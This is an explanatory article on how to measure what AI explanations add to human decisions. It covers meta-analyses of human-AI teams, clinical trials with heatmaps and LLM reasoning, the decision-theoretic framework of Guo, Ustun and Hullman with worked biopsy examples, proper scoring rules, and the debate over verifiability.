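# How to Measure What Explanations Add to Decisions People Make with AI

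## What explanations are meant to add, and why a disappointing trial is hard to interpret

Many people now see an AI model's prediction when they make a decision. A radiologist sees a risk score next to a scan, or a loan officer sees an estimated chance of default, and the person still makes the final choice. An explanation is extra information about how the model reached its output. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops such explanations, partly on the expectation that people who can see why a model gave an answer will be better at judging when to follow it. Regulators reason similarly, and the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers of medical AI to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. Dozens of experiments have tested whether explanations help, and the average gain is small.

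In a 2023 trial published in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and her co-workers at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. An AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray behind the rating. Clinicians on their own were right about 73 percent of the time. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the rating alone raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the rating with the heatmap by 4.4, so the heatmap added 1.5 points. The team also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.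 These cut accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps that openly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help clinicians recover from this loss.

### Kinds of explanation

The heatmap is an example of feature scores, the most common family of explanations. Feature scores give each input (a blood pressure reading, a word, a patch of an image) a number for its contribution to one prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gets these numbers by altering the input slightly many times, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple model to the results. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The two methods can explain the same prediction very differently, as Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, noted in a blog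 post on the limits of the field.

Other explanations consist of cases. A doctor might see the most similar earlier patient for whom the model gave the same output, or the most similar one for whom it gave a different output. A counterfactual explanation can also be a small hypothetical change that would flip the result, such as how much more income an applicant would have needed for a model to approve a loan.

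A newer kind of explanation comes from inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to represent the first one's internal activity as a mix of many features, only a few of which are active for any given input. Researchers then describe each feature and can show a decision-maker which ones were active. Large language models can also explain an answer by writing out reasons in prose.

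### Complementarity, and how often teams reach it

Complementarity means that a human-AI team scores higher than both the human alone and the AI alone. Beating only the human is a weaker result and is easy to get when the AI is good. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe a study in which the same set-up produced both results. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI's help 69 percent. The help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but using the AI alone would have been better if only accuracy mattered. The team did achieve complementarity at classifying pictures of birds, scoring 90 percent, compared with 81 percent for people alone and 73 percent for the AI alone.

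Complementarity is possible. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups mixing doctors and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because the two make systematically different errors. But the researchers pooled those diagnoses, and the same benefit is harder to get when a person has to look at the AI's output and decide what to do with it.

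The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pools results from earlier experiments, examines that harder situation. They searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept only papers that reported performance for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since one experiment often has several conditions or outcome measures. The number of effect sizes is sometimes misreported as the number of studies, including in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025).

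Each effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI teams outperformed humans alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams outperformed the human by 0.46 when the human was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

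Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison, and the three researchers suggested that the field put less emphasis on explanations. The analysis gives limited support for that advice because it mostly compares experiments that included explanations with different experiments that didn't, and these also differ in their tasks, models and participants.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) better isolates the effect of the explanation. This meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks compares people who got an AI's prediction with people who also got an explanation. Across 7,706 participants, the explanation improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy in a study has a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of about 0.9 points.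 The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest, so 0.09 may be an overestimate. Compared with no support, prediction and explanation together improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations, most of which must come from the prediction. Haag found no significant difference between feature scores, example cases and counterfactuals.

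These results come largely from older predictive models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a regularly updated meta-analysis of studies of generative AI, in which AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the data. Its October 2026 run holds 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, teams beat humans alone by 0.53 but, in the 171 effect sizes where researchers also tested the AI alone, fell 0.35 short of the better of the human or AI alone. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone. This finding is exploratory, since the analysis looks at one study characteristic at a time and doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. It also measures gains against people with no AI, so the gains could be larger because the studies with explanations used better models.

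A recent trial shows how easily the effect of an explanation gets mixed up with the effect of more accurate advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI, and the others had help from GPT-4, by now an old model, in one of three formats. Those who read its step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. But asking for the reasoning also changed the diagnoses. The model was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning. When the team kept only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every group, the effect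 was no longer significant, although this discarded cases in which the AI's help mattered most.

### Why researchers often measure something else

Trials with professionals are slow and expensive, and much of the research doesn't measure decisions at all. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies, found two that gave clinicians an explanation and none that checked whether it influenced their decisions. Researchers tend to rely on substitutes, and Guo and colleagues name several, including faithfulness, people's ability to predict the model's output, and people's own opinion of the explanation.

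Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and what the model computed. A common test removes the inputs with the highest scores in the explanation and checks whether the output changes. Faithfulness is nearly essential for a developer looking for a bug. The Michigan heatmaps for the biased models correctly highlighted the irrelevant features those models relied on, but they did not improve the clinicians' decisions. A faithful explanation helps a doctor only if she can use it to draw a conclusion about the patient.

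The prediction test has a similar gap. Participants see a case and an explanation and guess the model's answer. Someone who does this perfectly also reproduces all the model's mistakes. To make her decision, she needs to know the patient's condition, or at least have some idea of when the model is likely to be wrong. Haag left such studies out of his meta-analysis because they measure a different task.

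Satisfaction and trust are the easiest measures to collect, by questionnaire, but the least safe to rely on. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice makes people trust the system more than they should. Perceived usability can also be a poor guide to accuracy. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making? (2020)* describes an earlier experiment in which more complex explanations slowed people down and seemed less usable to them, but did not significantly affect the accuracy of their decisions.

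An explanation can help even when the advice it comes with is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied how non-experts read radiology reports. On some tasks that both the people and the AI had got wrong, people switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong one. The researchers think the explanation made people reconsider their own reasoning. A study that measured only trust in the AI or agreement with it would have missed this.

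### What a null result can mean

So measuring the effect on decisions requires a trial with people. Suppose a hospital runs one, and clinicians who see the heatmap do no better than clinicians who see only the risk score. The heatmap may be unhelpful, but Hullman points out in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that the fault may equally lie with the task.

A trial may be disappointing because there was almost nothing to gain. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, of which 43 had none. Someone who answered "no lesion" every time without opening an image would get 86 percent right. Using the information in the scans could therefore raise accuracy by at most 14 percentage points, and by less if some scans are ambiguous. A score that penalizes missed lesions more heavily would leave more room for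 improvement. In other experiments, participants have too little information for even a perfectly rational person to work out the correct answer, and no explanation can change that.

A trial may also show no benefit because the scans are very informative and the clinicians already read them well. A heatmap that marks a white patch in the lower left lung is of little use to a radiologist who spotted the patch at once. The same heatmap might help a junior doctor, so a null result in one group of users is weak evidence about another.

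Clinicians may also miss something the heatmap could point out, and still not use the heatmap. They may be in a hurry, or not know how to read it. Jabbour attributed the difficulty in the Michigan trial to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. People may also lack the chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.31). With both, the estimate was +0.30, though it rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. No experiment in the set varied the feedback, so other differences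 between the studies could account for the gap. The gap is still a reason to doubt that a single session without feedback shows the full benefit people could get from an explanation.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7 percent with explanations added. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In a slightly different group, the gains and losses could have cancelled out.

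If the task has no room for improvement, the hospital should look for another task. If its clinicians already know what the heatmap marks, it needs different information or different users. If they fail to use the heatmap, it might try training or a better display. The hospital cannot learn from the trial alone which of these situations it is in, so Guo and colleagues propose measuring the value of an explanation at three levels. The theoretic value is the most that the case information could improve decisions beyond what someone could achieve knowing only how common each outcome is. Researchers can estimate it before recruiting participants, and a low value means that the task has no room for improvement. The human-complementary value is the part of the theoretic value that people's decisions do not already capture. Measuring it requires a record of their decisions on the same cases before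 they see the explanation. If it is close to zero, their decisions already capture what the explanation could help them gain. The behavioural value, which a trial measures, is the change in people's average score that the explanation causes. When the first two values are large and the behavioural value is small, people had room to improve but improved little, and the hospital can examine how the heatmap presents its information and how clinicians use it.

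## Stating the task as a decision problem

All three values are differences between average scores. Before calculating them, an evaluator has to settle what people are deciding and what makes one decision better than another. Guo and colleagues do this with a format from statistical decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. They state the task as a decision problem, which consists of states, actions, a score, signals and a joint distribution.

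### The parts of a biopsy decision

Suppose a physician has to decide whether a patient should have a biopsy, an invasive procedure that removes tissue for testing. The right choice depends on a fact the physician does not yet know, called the state. The patient either has the disease (s = 1) or does not (s = 0). The possible actions are to do the biopsy (a = 1) or not (a = 0).

The score assigns a number to each action in each state. In the example used by Guo and colleagues, a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. Doing no biopsy scores ε in both states, where ε is between 0 and 1. If the physician believes the chance of disease is p, the expected score of a biopsy is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and the expected score of no biopsy is ε. A biopsy is therefore the better action when p is above ε, no biopsy is better when p is below ε, and the two are equally good when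 p = ε.

So ε is the level of suspicion that justifies the procedure. At ε = 0.1, the physician should do a biopsy on anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of disease. Missing a disease then loses 0.9 compared with the best action and a needless biopsy loses 0.1, so a miss is nine times as bad. An earlier version of the paper gave a score of 0 to a biopsy that finds the disease, −100 to a needless one and −10 to no biopsy. Adding 100 to each and dividing by 100 gives 1, 0 and 0.9 without changing any of the physician's choices. Under that score, she should do a biopsy only when she is more than 90 percent sure of the disease, which is an odd rule for a suspected cancer. The numbers were only an illustration, but they show why it helps to write the score down so that a clinician can object to it before the study starts.

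The signals are everything the physician sees before acting, which can include the case features X (age, symptoms, a scan), the model's prediction Ŷ and an explanation Z. The joint distribution gives the frequency of each combination of signal and state. The evaluator estimates it from labelled cases, which are past cases with a known outcome. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled cases, and 200 of those patients had the disease. The model flagged 250 patients, of whom 150 had the disease, and 50 of the 750 unflagged patients also had it. The base rate is then 20 percent, and the chance of disease is 60 percent with a flag and about 7 percent without one. At ε = 0.1, the physician should biopsy only the flagged patients. At ε = 0.05, she should biopsy everyone, so the flag is no use to her, even though the model and the patients are the same.

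Simple counting works here because the signal has only two values. Richer signals, such as scans, need other methods because no two are identical. The labelled cases must also resemble the ones that people will face. That is hard to arrange for biopsies because, as Guo and colleagues note, nobody observes the state when the physician does no biopsy. A hospital that counted only its biopsied patients would probably overestimate how common the disease is.

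### Asking for beliefs as well as actions

A physician's choice of action reveals only whether her belief lies above or below ε. Researchers can learn more by also asking her for a probability, but they need to score her answer in a way that encourages honesty. A proper scoring rule does this because no report has a higher expected score than her true belief.

The quadratic rule, a common example, gives a report r the score 1 − (r − s)². For someone whose true belief is p, the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², which is highest when r = p. A participant whose belief is 30 percent can expect 0.79 if she reports 30 percent and 0.70 if she reports zero. The rule 1 − |r − s| isn't proper, though it looks just as reasonable. Under this rule, her expected score is 0.58 if she reports 30 percent and 0.70 if she reports zero, so a sensible participant will exaggerate. A researcher who took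 her report as her true belief would mistake an effect of the payment scheme for overconfidence.

Any score for actions can be converted into a proper scoring rule for beliefs. The evaluator takes the reported probability, finds the best action for someone who believes it, and awards the score of that action:

Ŝ(p, s) = S(a*(p), s), where a*(p) is the best action at belief p.

In the biopsy example, a report above ε scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and a report below ε scores ε. At exactly ε the evaluator can choose either action, as long as the choice is fixed in advance. A false report cannot raise the physician's expected score, because it can only change the action, and a truthful report already leads to the best action given the physician's belief. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) sets out the converse, that for every proper scoring rule there is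 a decision with the same payoffs. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that converting between the two leaves the value of every signal unchanged, so an evaluator can calculate with whichever is easier.

However, the converted rule is a poor tool for collecting beliefs. At ε = 0.1, reports of 20 percent and 90 percent always earn the same score, so a participant has no reason to be exact. In the terms of *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), the rule is proper but not strictly proper, because the true belief is not the only best report. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, so a study can use it to reward people for their reported probabilities, and then put those reports into the converted rule to see what decisions they imply.

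Asking for both a probability and an action helps locate a problem. In the hospital example, a flagged patient has a 60 percent chance of disease. A physician who puts it at 5 percent and does no biopsy has acted consistently with her belief but missed what the flag meant. Another who says 60 percent and still does no biopsy has the information but has failed to apply it. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, recommends collecting both answers for this reason. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) divides the possible losses more finely. People may start from the wrong base rate, fail to read the information in the display, combine the two incorrectly, or choose the wrong action for the belief they end up with. A reported probability separates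 the last error from the others. To separate the other three, researchers need to ask further questions, such as what people think the base rate is before they see the first case.

Proper scoring rules guarantee honest reports only if participants want the highest expected score. The guarantee can fail for people who also dislike risk, the subject of *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). Under the quadratic rule, a cautious person can shift her report towards 50 percent, where she gets the same payment whatever happens. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) argues that a single report is compatible with infinitely many true beliefs, some higher than the report and some lower, unless the researcher makes assumptions about how the person values the payments. One remedy is to let the score set the chance of winning a fixed prize, because anyone who maximizes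 expected utility wants the best chance of the prize, however much she dislikes risk. This remedy doesn't help participants who don't understand the rule, a practical problem that Hullman and colleagues acknowledge.

### How the choice of state changes the test

The state is fairly obvious for a diagnosis, but less so when a developer uses explanations to debug a model. In the version by Guo and colleagues, the states are the possible correct labels for a set of new test cases, the action is a revised model, and the score is the share of those cases that the revised model gets right. An evaluator could instead make the fault the state and give the developer a point for naming it, as in the framework's treatment of model auditing. The two tests can give different results, because a developer may name the fault but be unable to repair it, or improve the model without working out what was wrong.

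Guo and colleagues consider a similar choice for pictures that show which concepts a model has learned. One score could reward developers for recognizing distinct concepts, another for improving the model's performance. They find the second a more compelling demonstration of practical value. Hullman suggests the same shift for a developer who suspects that a model's training data included toxic comments. The state could be whether the data included them, or whether a fix based on the explanation makes the model less toxic on new inputs. The second is closer to what the developer wants, but it also depends on how good the available fixes are, so a useful explanation could fail the test because no one knows how to act on it.

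The loan example shows a bigger difference. A lender's model has rejected an applicant, and by law the lender must tell her the main reasons. Guo and colleagues make her action a changed application. The state is the gap between the result she wants and the result the model gives to the changed version, and the score is minus the square of this gap. If she needs a 1 and the new application gets 0.8, she scores −0.04. (Strictly, the gap depends on what she does, whereas a state should be settled before she acts. Making the model's unknown rule the state avoids this and gives the same test.)

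This version tests whether she can find out what would satisfy the model. A faithful explanation could be what she needs because she is uncertain about the model itself, whereas the faithful heatmaps in the Michigan trial didn't protect clinicians from a biased model. This version doesn't consider whether she could afford the repayments. If the state were whether she would be able to repay, and the action were whether to borrow, a faithful account of a bad model could lead her into debt. The score also ignores effort, so closing an unused credit card counts the same as doubling her income if both have the same effect on the model's output. In another version that Guo and colleagues mention, the lender gives her a list of changes that would work, and she decides whether any is worth the trouble. A score for that decision would have to include the effort and expense of each change and what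 the loan is worth to her.

### What participants have to know

The evaluator may have all of this written down while the participants have to guess at it. Hullman argues that researchers need to tell participants, at minimum, the possible actions, the possible states, how the scoring works and the base rates.

Researchers often leave out the base rate and give the model's overall accuracy instead, which may not be enough. Suppose participants learn only that a model is right for 80 percent of 1,000 patients and has flagged 100 of them. If all 200 errors are missed diseases, then 200 of the 900 patients without a flag are ill, or 22 percent, and at ε = 0.1 all 900 should have a biopsy. If half of the errors are false alarms instead, all 100 flagged patients are healthy, and 100 of the other 900 are ill, or about 11 percent. The overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so participants can't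 tell from it whether a flagged patient is likely to be ill.

Separate error rates solve this when participants also know the base rate. The model in the hospital example flags 75 percent of patients with the disease and 12.5 percent of those without it, and the base rate is 20 percent. Bayes' rule gives the chance of disease after a flag as (0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.125) = 0.6. If the display showed "60 percent", participants wouldn't need the base rate. Few people can do the Bayes calculation in their heads, so researchers may do better to show labelled practice cases first, or to give the correct answer after each decision.

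Most experiments have not met this standard. Hullman, Kale and Hartline took a random sample of 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In their 2024 draft, 11 of these had tasks with no correct answer to compare against, such as judging music recommendations. The other 35 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying too much on the AI. Only 6 of the 35 gave participants in every condition enough information to identify the best decision, even in principle, and another 5 did so in some conditions. The reviewers counted a study as failing if its report was too vague to tell, which affected a few studies. The published version, *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025), revises the count to 10 of 39 studies that gave enough information in at least one condition.

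A study that fails this test can still be informative. If researchers assigned the explanation at random and everything else was equal, a difference in accuracy between the groups is an effect of the explanation. But they can't conclude that participants were biased, because participants may have understood the task differently and responded sensibly. They also can't say how much of the possible improvement participants achieved. Comparing participants' accuracy with perfect accuracy wouldn't measure this, because even a physician who makes perfect use of the model's flags will sometimes do a needless biopsy.

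### Scoring people by a rule they were not given

Some of the studies in the review told participants one scoring rule and then analysed their answers with another, usually plain accuracy. This can reverse a result. Suppose a study tells physicians to use the biopsy score with ε = 0.1, and 8 of its 100 patients have the disease. Without a heatmap, every patient appears to have an 8 percent chance of disease, so the physicians rightly do no biopsies. With the heatmap, they can pick out 20 patients of whom 6 have the disease, a 30 percent chance, and they rightly biopsy those 20. The heatmap improves their biopsy score but lowers their accuracy from 92 to 84 percent.

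| | Biopsies | Diseases found | Total score at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without heatmap | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 | 92% |
| With heatmap | 20 | 6 of 8 | 14 | 84% |

The heatmap raised the physicians' score by 40 percent under the rule they followed, but it lowered their accuracy, which treats a needless biopsy and a missed disease as equally bad. Researchers who reported only accuracy might conclude that the heatmap had caused physicians to over-diagnose, even though the physicians had followed their instructions. If researchers care about accuracy, they should tell participants so at the start. Reported probabilities are safer, because researchers who collect them under one proper rule can apply other proper rules to them later.

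Jessica Hullman thinks it is a mistake to leave the scoring vague, as some researchers do on purpose because real decisions don't come with a scoring rule. People don't have their real goals in an experiment, so each will make a different guess about what to aim for. The researchers then can't separate the variation among those guesses from the effect they wanted to study.

Complete instructions do not guarantee a sensible task, though. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study of election forecasts in which participants choose whether to vote, and they earn a bonus if their candidate wins. Voting is free and does not affect the simulated result, so neither choice is better and no forecast display can improve the decision. If voting costs 25 cents, the best choice is never to vote. A participant who understands the rules will then ignore the forecast, so the study measures confusion about the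 rules instead of how people use forecasts.

### Purposes that are hard to score

Some reasons for wanting an explanation don't fit this format well. One difficulty is a lack of useful past data. An investor choosing among start-ups that might transform an industry can't assume that earlier start-ups are a guide, so there is little basis for estimating the joint distribution. A clinical researcher described a related problem in intensive medicine in a comment on Jessica Hullman's blog. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and staff prevent it, the records can't show whether the prediction was right. The possible actions also range from hanging a bag of fluids to calling the resuscitation team.

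Other objections would apply even with perfect data. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's post about the framework argued that a radiologist who is responsible for her diagnoses may refuse to rely on a model she can't question, even one more accurate than most radiologists. An explanation might persuade her to use the model, and so be worthwhile even if her decisions were slightly worse than they would be with the unexplained model. Another commenter argued that subjecting someone to a black box is a minor violation of respect for persons, a principle from the Belmont Report, the 1979 US statement of ethics for research on human subjects. In one of his examples, a loan officer learns that a model rejected an applicant because being trans gives her less job security. The officer might then approve the loan, and score worse on predicting repayment as a result.

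Guo and colleagues accept that past data or any single measure of utility can be questionable for some decisions. They suggest that analysis across many scoring rules can help somewhat, and leave the rest to future work. Replying to the second commenter, Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the decision problem itself may be wrong. She added that most explainability researchers are not exploring such cases and struggle to state their goals even where scoring is appropriate.

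That is a fair criticism of the field, but the reply answers only part of the objection. Trying many scoring rules helps when people disagree about how bad each error is. It doesn't help the investor, because each rule still requires a joint distribution.

The framework can account for much of the point about responsibility if the trial lets people decline the tool. Say radiologists are right 80 percent of the time alone, 90 percent with an unexplained model and 88 percent with an explained one. If they use the unexplained model for 30 percent of patients, their overall accuracy is 83 percent. If they use the explained one for 80 percent, it is 86.4 percent. A trial that forced everyone to use the model would make the unexplained version look better, even though the explained one leads to higher accuracy when radiologists can choose. This accounts for the effect on patients, but not for the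 radiologist's own interest in being able to defend her decision.

An evaluator could also add a penalty for discrimination to the loan officer's score, if someone thought of it beforehand. But people may discover from the explanation that the score left something out. The rejected applicant's claim to reasons is harder to include because it doesn't depend on whether they help her make better decisions. The lender would still owe her reasons even if a trial found that they did nothing for her next application.

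## Computing the most that any explanation could add

Once an evaluator has written the task down, she can work out how well anyone could possibly do at it, before recruiting a single participant. She imagines an ideal agent who sees some signal V and knows how often each state occurs with each value of V. The agent updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Her average score is the rational benchmark:

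R(V) = Σ_v p(v) × max_a Σ_s p(s | v) S(a, s)

For each value v of the signal V, the agent calculates the expected score of every action and chooses the action with the highest. The benchmark is the average of these highest expected scores over all values of V. Nobody who sees only V can beat it on average, though a lucky person might over a few cases.

The prior-only score is the same calculation for an agent who sees nothing about the individual case, and so has to take the same action every time:

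R(∅) = max_a Σ_s p(s) S(a, s)

The value of the information in V is R(V) − R(∅). When V is the full set of case features X, this value is called the theoretic value.

### A task with two features

Suppose a doctor has to say whether a patient has a disease and is scored on accuracy. She has two pieces of information, a symptom (x1) that is present (1) or absent (0) and a test result (x2) that is positive (1) or negative (0). The four combinations are equally common.

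| x1 | x2 | Chance of disease | Best answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Disease | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | No disease | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | No disease | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | No disease | 0.9 |

The base rate is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.425. Someone who knows only the base rate should always answer "no disease" and will be right 57.5 percent of the time, so R(∅) = 0.575. An ideal agent who sees both features is right (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 4 of the time, so R(X) = 0.775. The theoretic value is 0.775 − 0.575 = 0.20. No explanation of these two features can get anyone past 77.5 percent, because the remaining errors come from chance.

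The two scores also help interpret results from real people. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), which applies them to charts, points out that people who score below R(∅) may have learned nothing useful from what they saw. In this example, doctors who were right 56 percent of the time would have done better to answer "no disease" without looking at any of the information. If they were right 60 percent of the time over many cases, they must have been using some of it.

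### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that, for most explanations in the literature, measuring an explanation by how much it raises the benchmark always gives zero.

Let Z be an explanation that a program computes from the features X and the prediction Ŷ. An ideal agent who already has X and Ŷ could run the same program herself. Any plan that uses Z is therefore open to her without it, and R(X, Ŷ) is at least as high as R(X, Ŷ, Z). But someone who receives Z can always ignore it, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) is at least as high as R(X, Ŷ). The two must be equal:

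R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

Seeing the explanation also can't change her estimate of the chance of disease because, given x and ŷ, the explanation is the same whether or not the patient is ill.

Guo and colleagues get this result from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. A garbling of a signal is another signal computed from it, possibly with added noise. Blackwell showed that one signal is at least as good as a second for every decision problem if and only if the second is equivalent to a garbling of the first. The theorem also covers explanations with a random element, such as LIME's feature scores, which can vary slightly each time because LIME's alterations are random. That randomness is unrelated to the patient. If X includes everything the model used, the prediction is also a garbling of X, so R(X, Ŷ) = R(X), and R(X) is the ceiling for anyone who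 has the features, the prediction and the explanation.

The proof has limits. A doctor who examines the patient in person may know things that are missing from X, which makes the ceiling harder to estimate. An explanation that brings in outside evidence, such as a passage from a medical textbook, isn't computed from X and Ŷ alone, as the proof requires. The proof also assumes that the agent knows how the model behaves. The rejected loan applicant doesn't, so an explanation of the model could help her even if she were an ideal agent.

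### How explanations can help people who are not ideal

Where the proof applies, an explanation can help only if people make imperfect use of the information they already have, which is safe to assume. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people may misinterpret an AI's advice or give it too much or too little weight. Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of imperfect agent and ask what an explanation could do for each.

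A misinformed agent sees the features with some error. Suppose the doctor always recognizes the symptom but misreads the test in one case out of five. When the symptom is present and she reads the test as positive, the chance of disease is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, not 0.9. If she allows for her mistakes, she will be right 71.5 percent of the time. An explanation that stated the test result plainly could raise this to 77.5 percent, a gain of 6 percentage points for her, but it would add nothing for an ideal agent. Guo and colleagues think people who offer feature scores implicitly make a similar assumption, that learning how the scores relate to the disease takes less effort than learning how the raw features do.

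A misoptimizing agent has the right beliefs but acts on them unreliably, perhaps because she is short of time. Guo and colleagues model this with a softmax rule, which makes the better action more likely but not certain. In the simplest form of the rule, a doctor who correctly puts the chance of disease at 90 percent still answers "no disease" 31 percent of the time. Over the four combinations she is right 58.8 percent of the time, barely better than someone who never looks at the patient. An explanation might help her judge whether to trust the model by letting her check whether the highlighted features are the ones she expects to matter. In one version, the more likely she thinks the prediction is to be correct, the more often she follows it, and otherwise she makes her own choice. When both features are present and the model predicts disease, this raises her accuracy from 65 to about 88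 percent. The account is slightly odd, since a doctor with the right beliefs about the disease already knows how likely the prediction is to be correct, so the explanation would have to help by making that knowledge easier to act on.

An uninformed agent knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the disease. She can't judge whether a feature score is sensible, so to help her, the explanation would have to include direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as part of explainable AI.

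All three agents change their decisions only when they have a reason of their own. Real people can be less careful, and an explanation can make them trust a wrong prediction more. The proof doesn't limit how much worse an explanation can make people's decisions, so one that doesn't help an ideal agent can still harm them.

### Whether people have to be able to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues for a simpler theory, that an explanation is useful in a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In the paper's main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. Finding a path can take a long time, but anyone can follow the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. Even here, a faulty path doesn't prove that there is no way through.

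Checking can make a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10 percent of the time but gives explanations that reveal perfectly whether it is right. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone can accept the correct answers and work out the rest, and will be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent of the time. (This assumes that she is equally good at the images the AI gets right and those it gets wrong.)

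Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. If an AI highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace, the reader can see that the answer is correct. But if it highlights the favorable opening of a film review to justify calling the review positive, the reader may miss that the review ends by calling the film terrible. A model can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason, and a careful user may then reject it.

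Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and the team achieved complementarity in all five. The team did not achieve it in 21 of the other 24. It did in the remaining three, but people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and the five successes involve very different tasks from most of the failures. Complementarity is also a strict test, which an explanation can fail even when it improves people's decisions, though Fok and Weld are wary of such gains because people may just be deferring to a better AI.

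Guo and colleagues reply that only the uninformed agent needs to get information about the state directly from the explanation. Other people can benefit if they know something about the task and the explanation fits with what they know. In this reply, Guo and colleagues treat verifiability more narrowly than Fok and Weld do. An ideal agent learns nothing from the path through the maze, since she would see at once whether the maze has a solution. The path helps ordinary people because checking a path is easier than finding one, which is the kind of benefit that Guo and colleagues have in mind. Fok and Weld also describe verification as a spectrum, and say that an explanation may help enough just by making checking easier.

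The real disagreement is about uncertain tasks. In the two-feature example, a patient with the symptom but no positive test has a 30 percent chance of disease, and nobody can verify either answer. The doctor who misreads tests still gains 6 points from having the result stated plainly. The claim that explanations help only through verification is therefore false if "verify" means finding out whether the answer is correct. If it means getting a better idea of how likely the answer is to be correct, the claim is hard to dispute, but it amounts to little more than that an explanation has to inform its reader. Fok and Weld's observation that feature scores rarely produce complementarity in practice is easier to defend, since the imperfect agents show only that feature scores could help, not that they often do.

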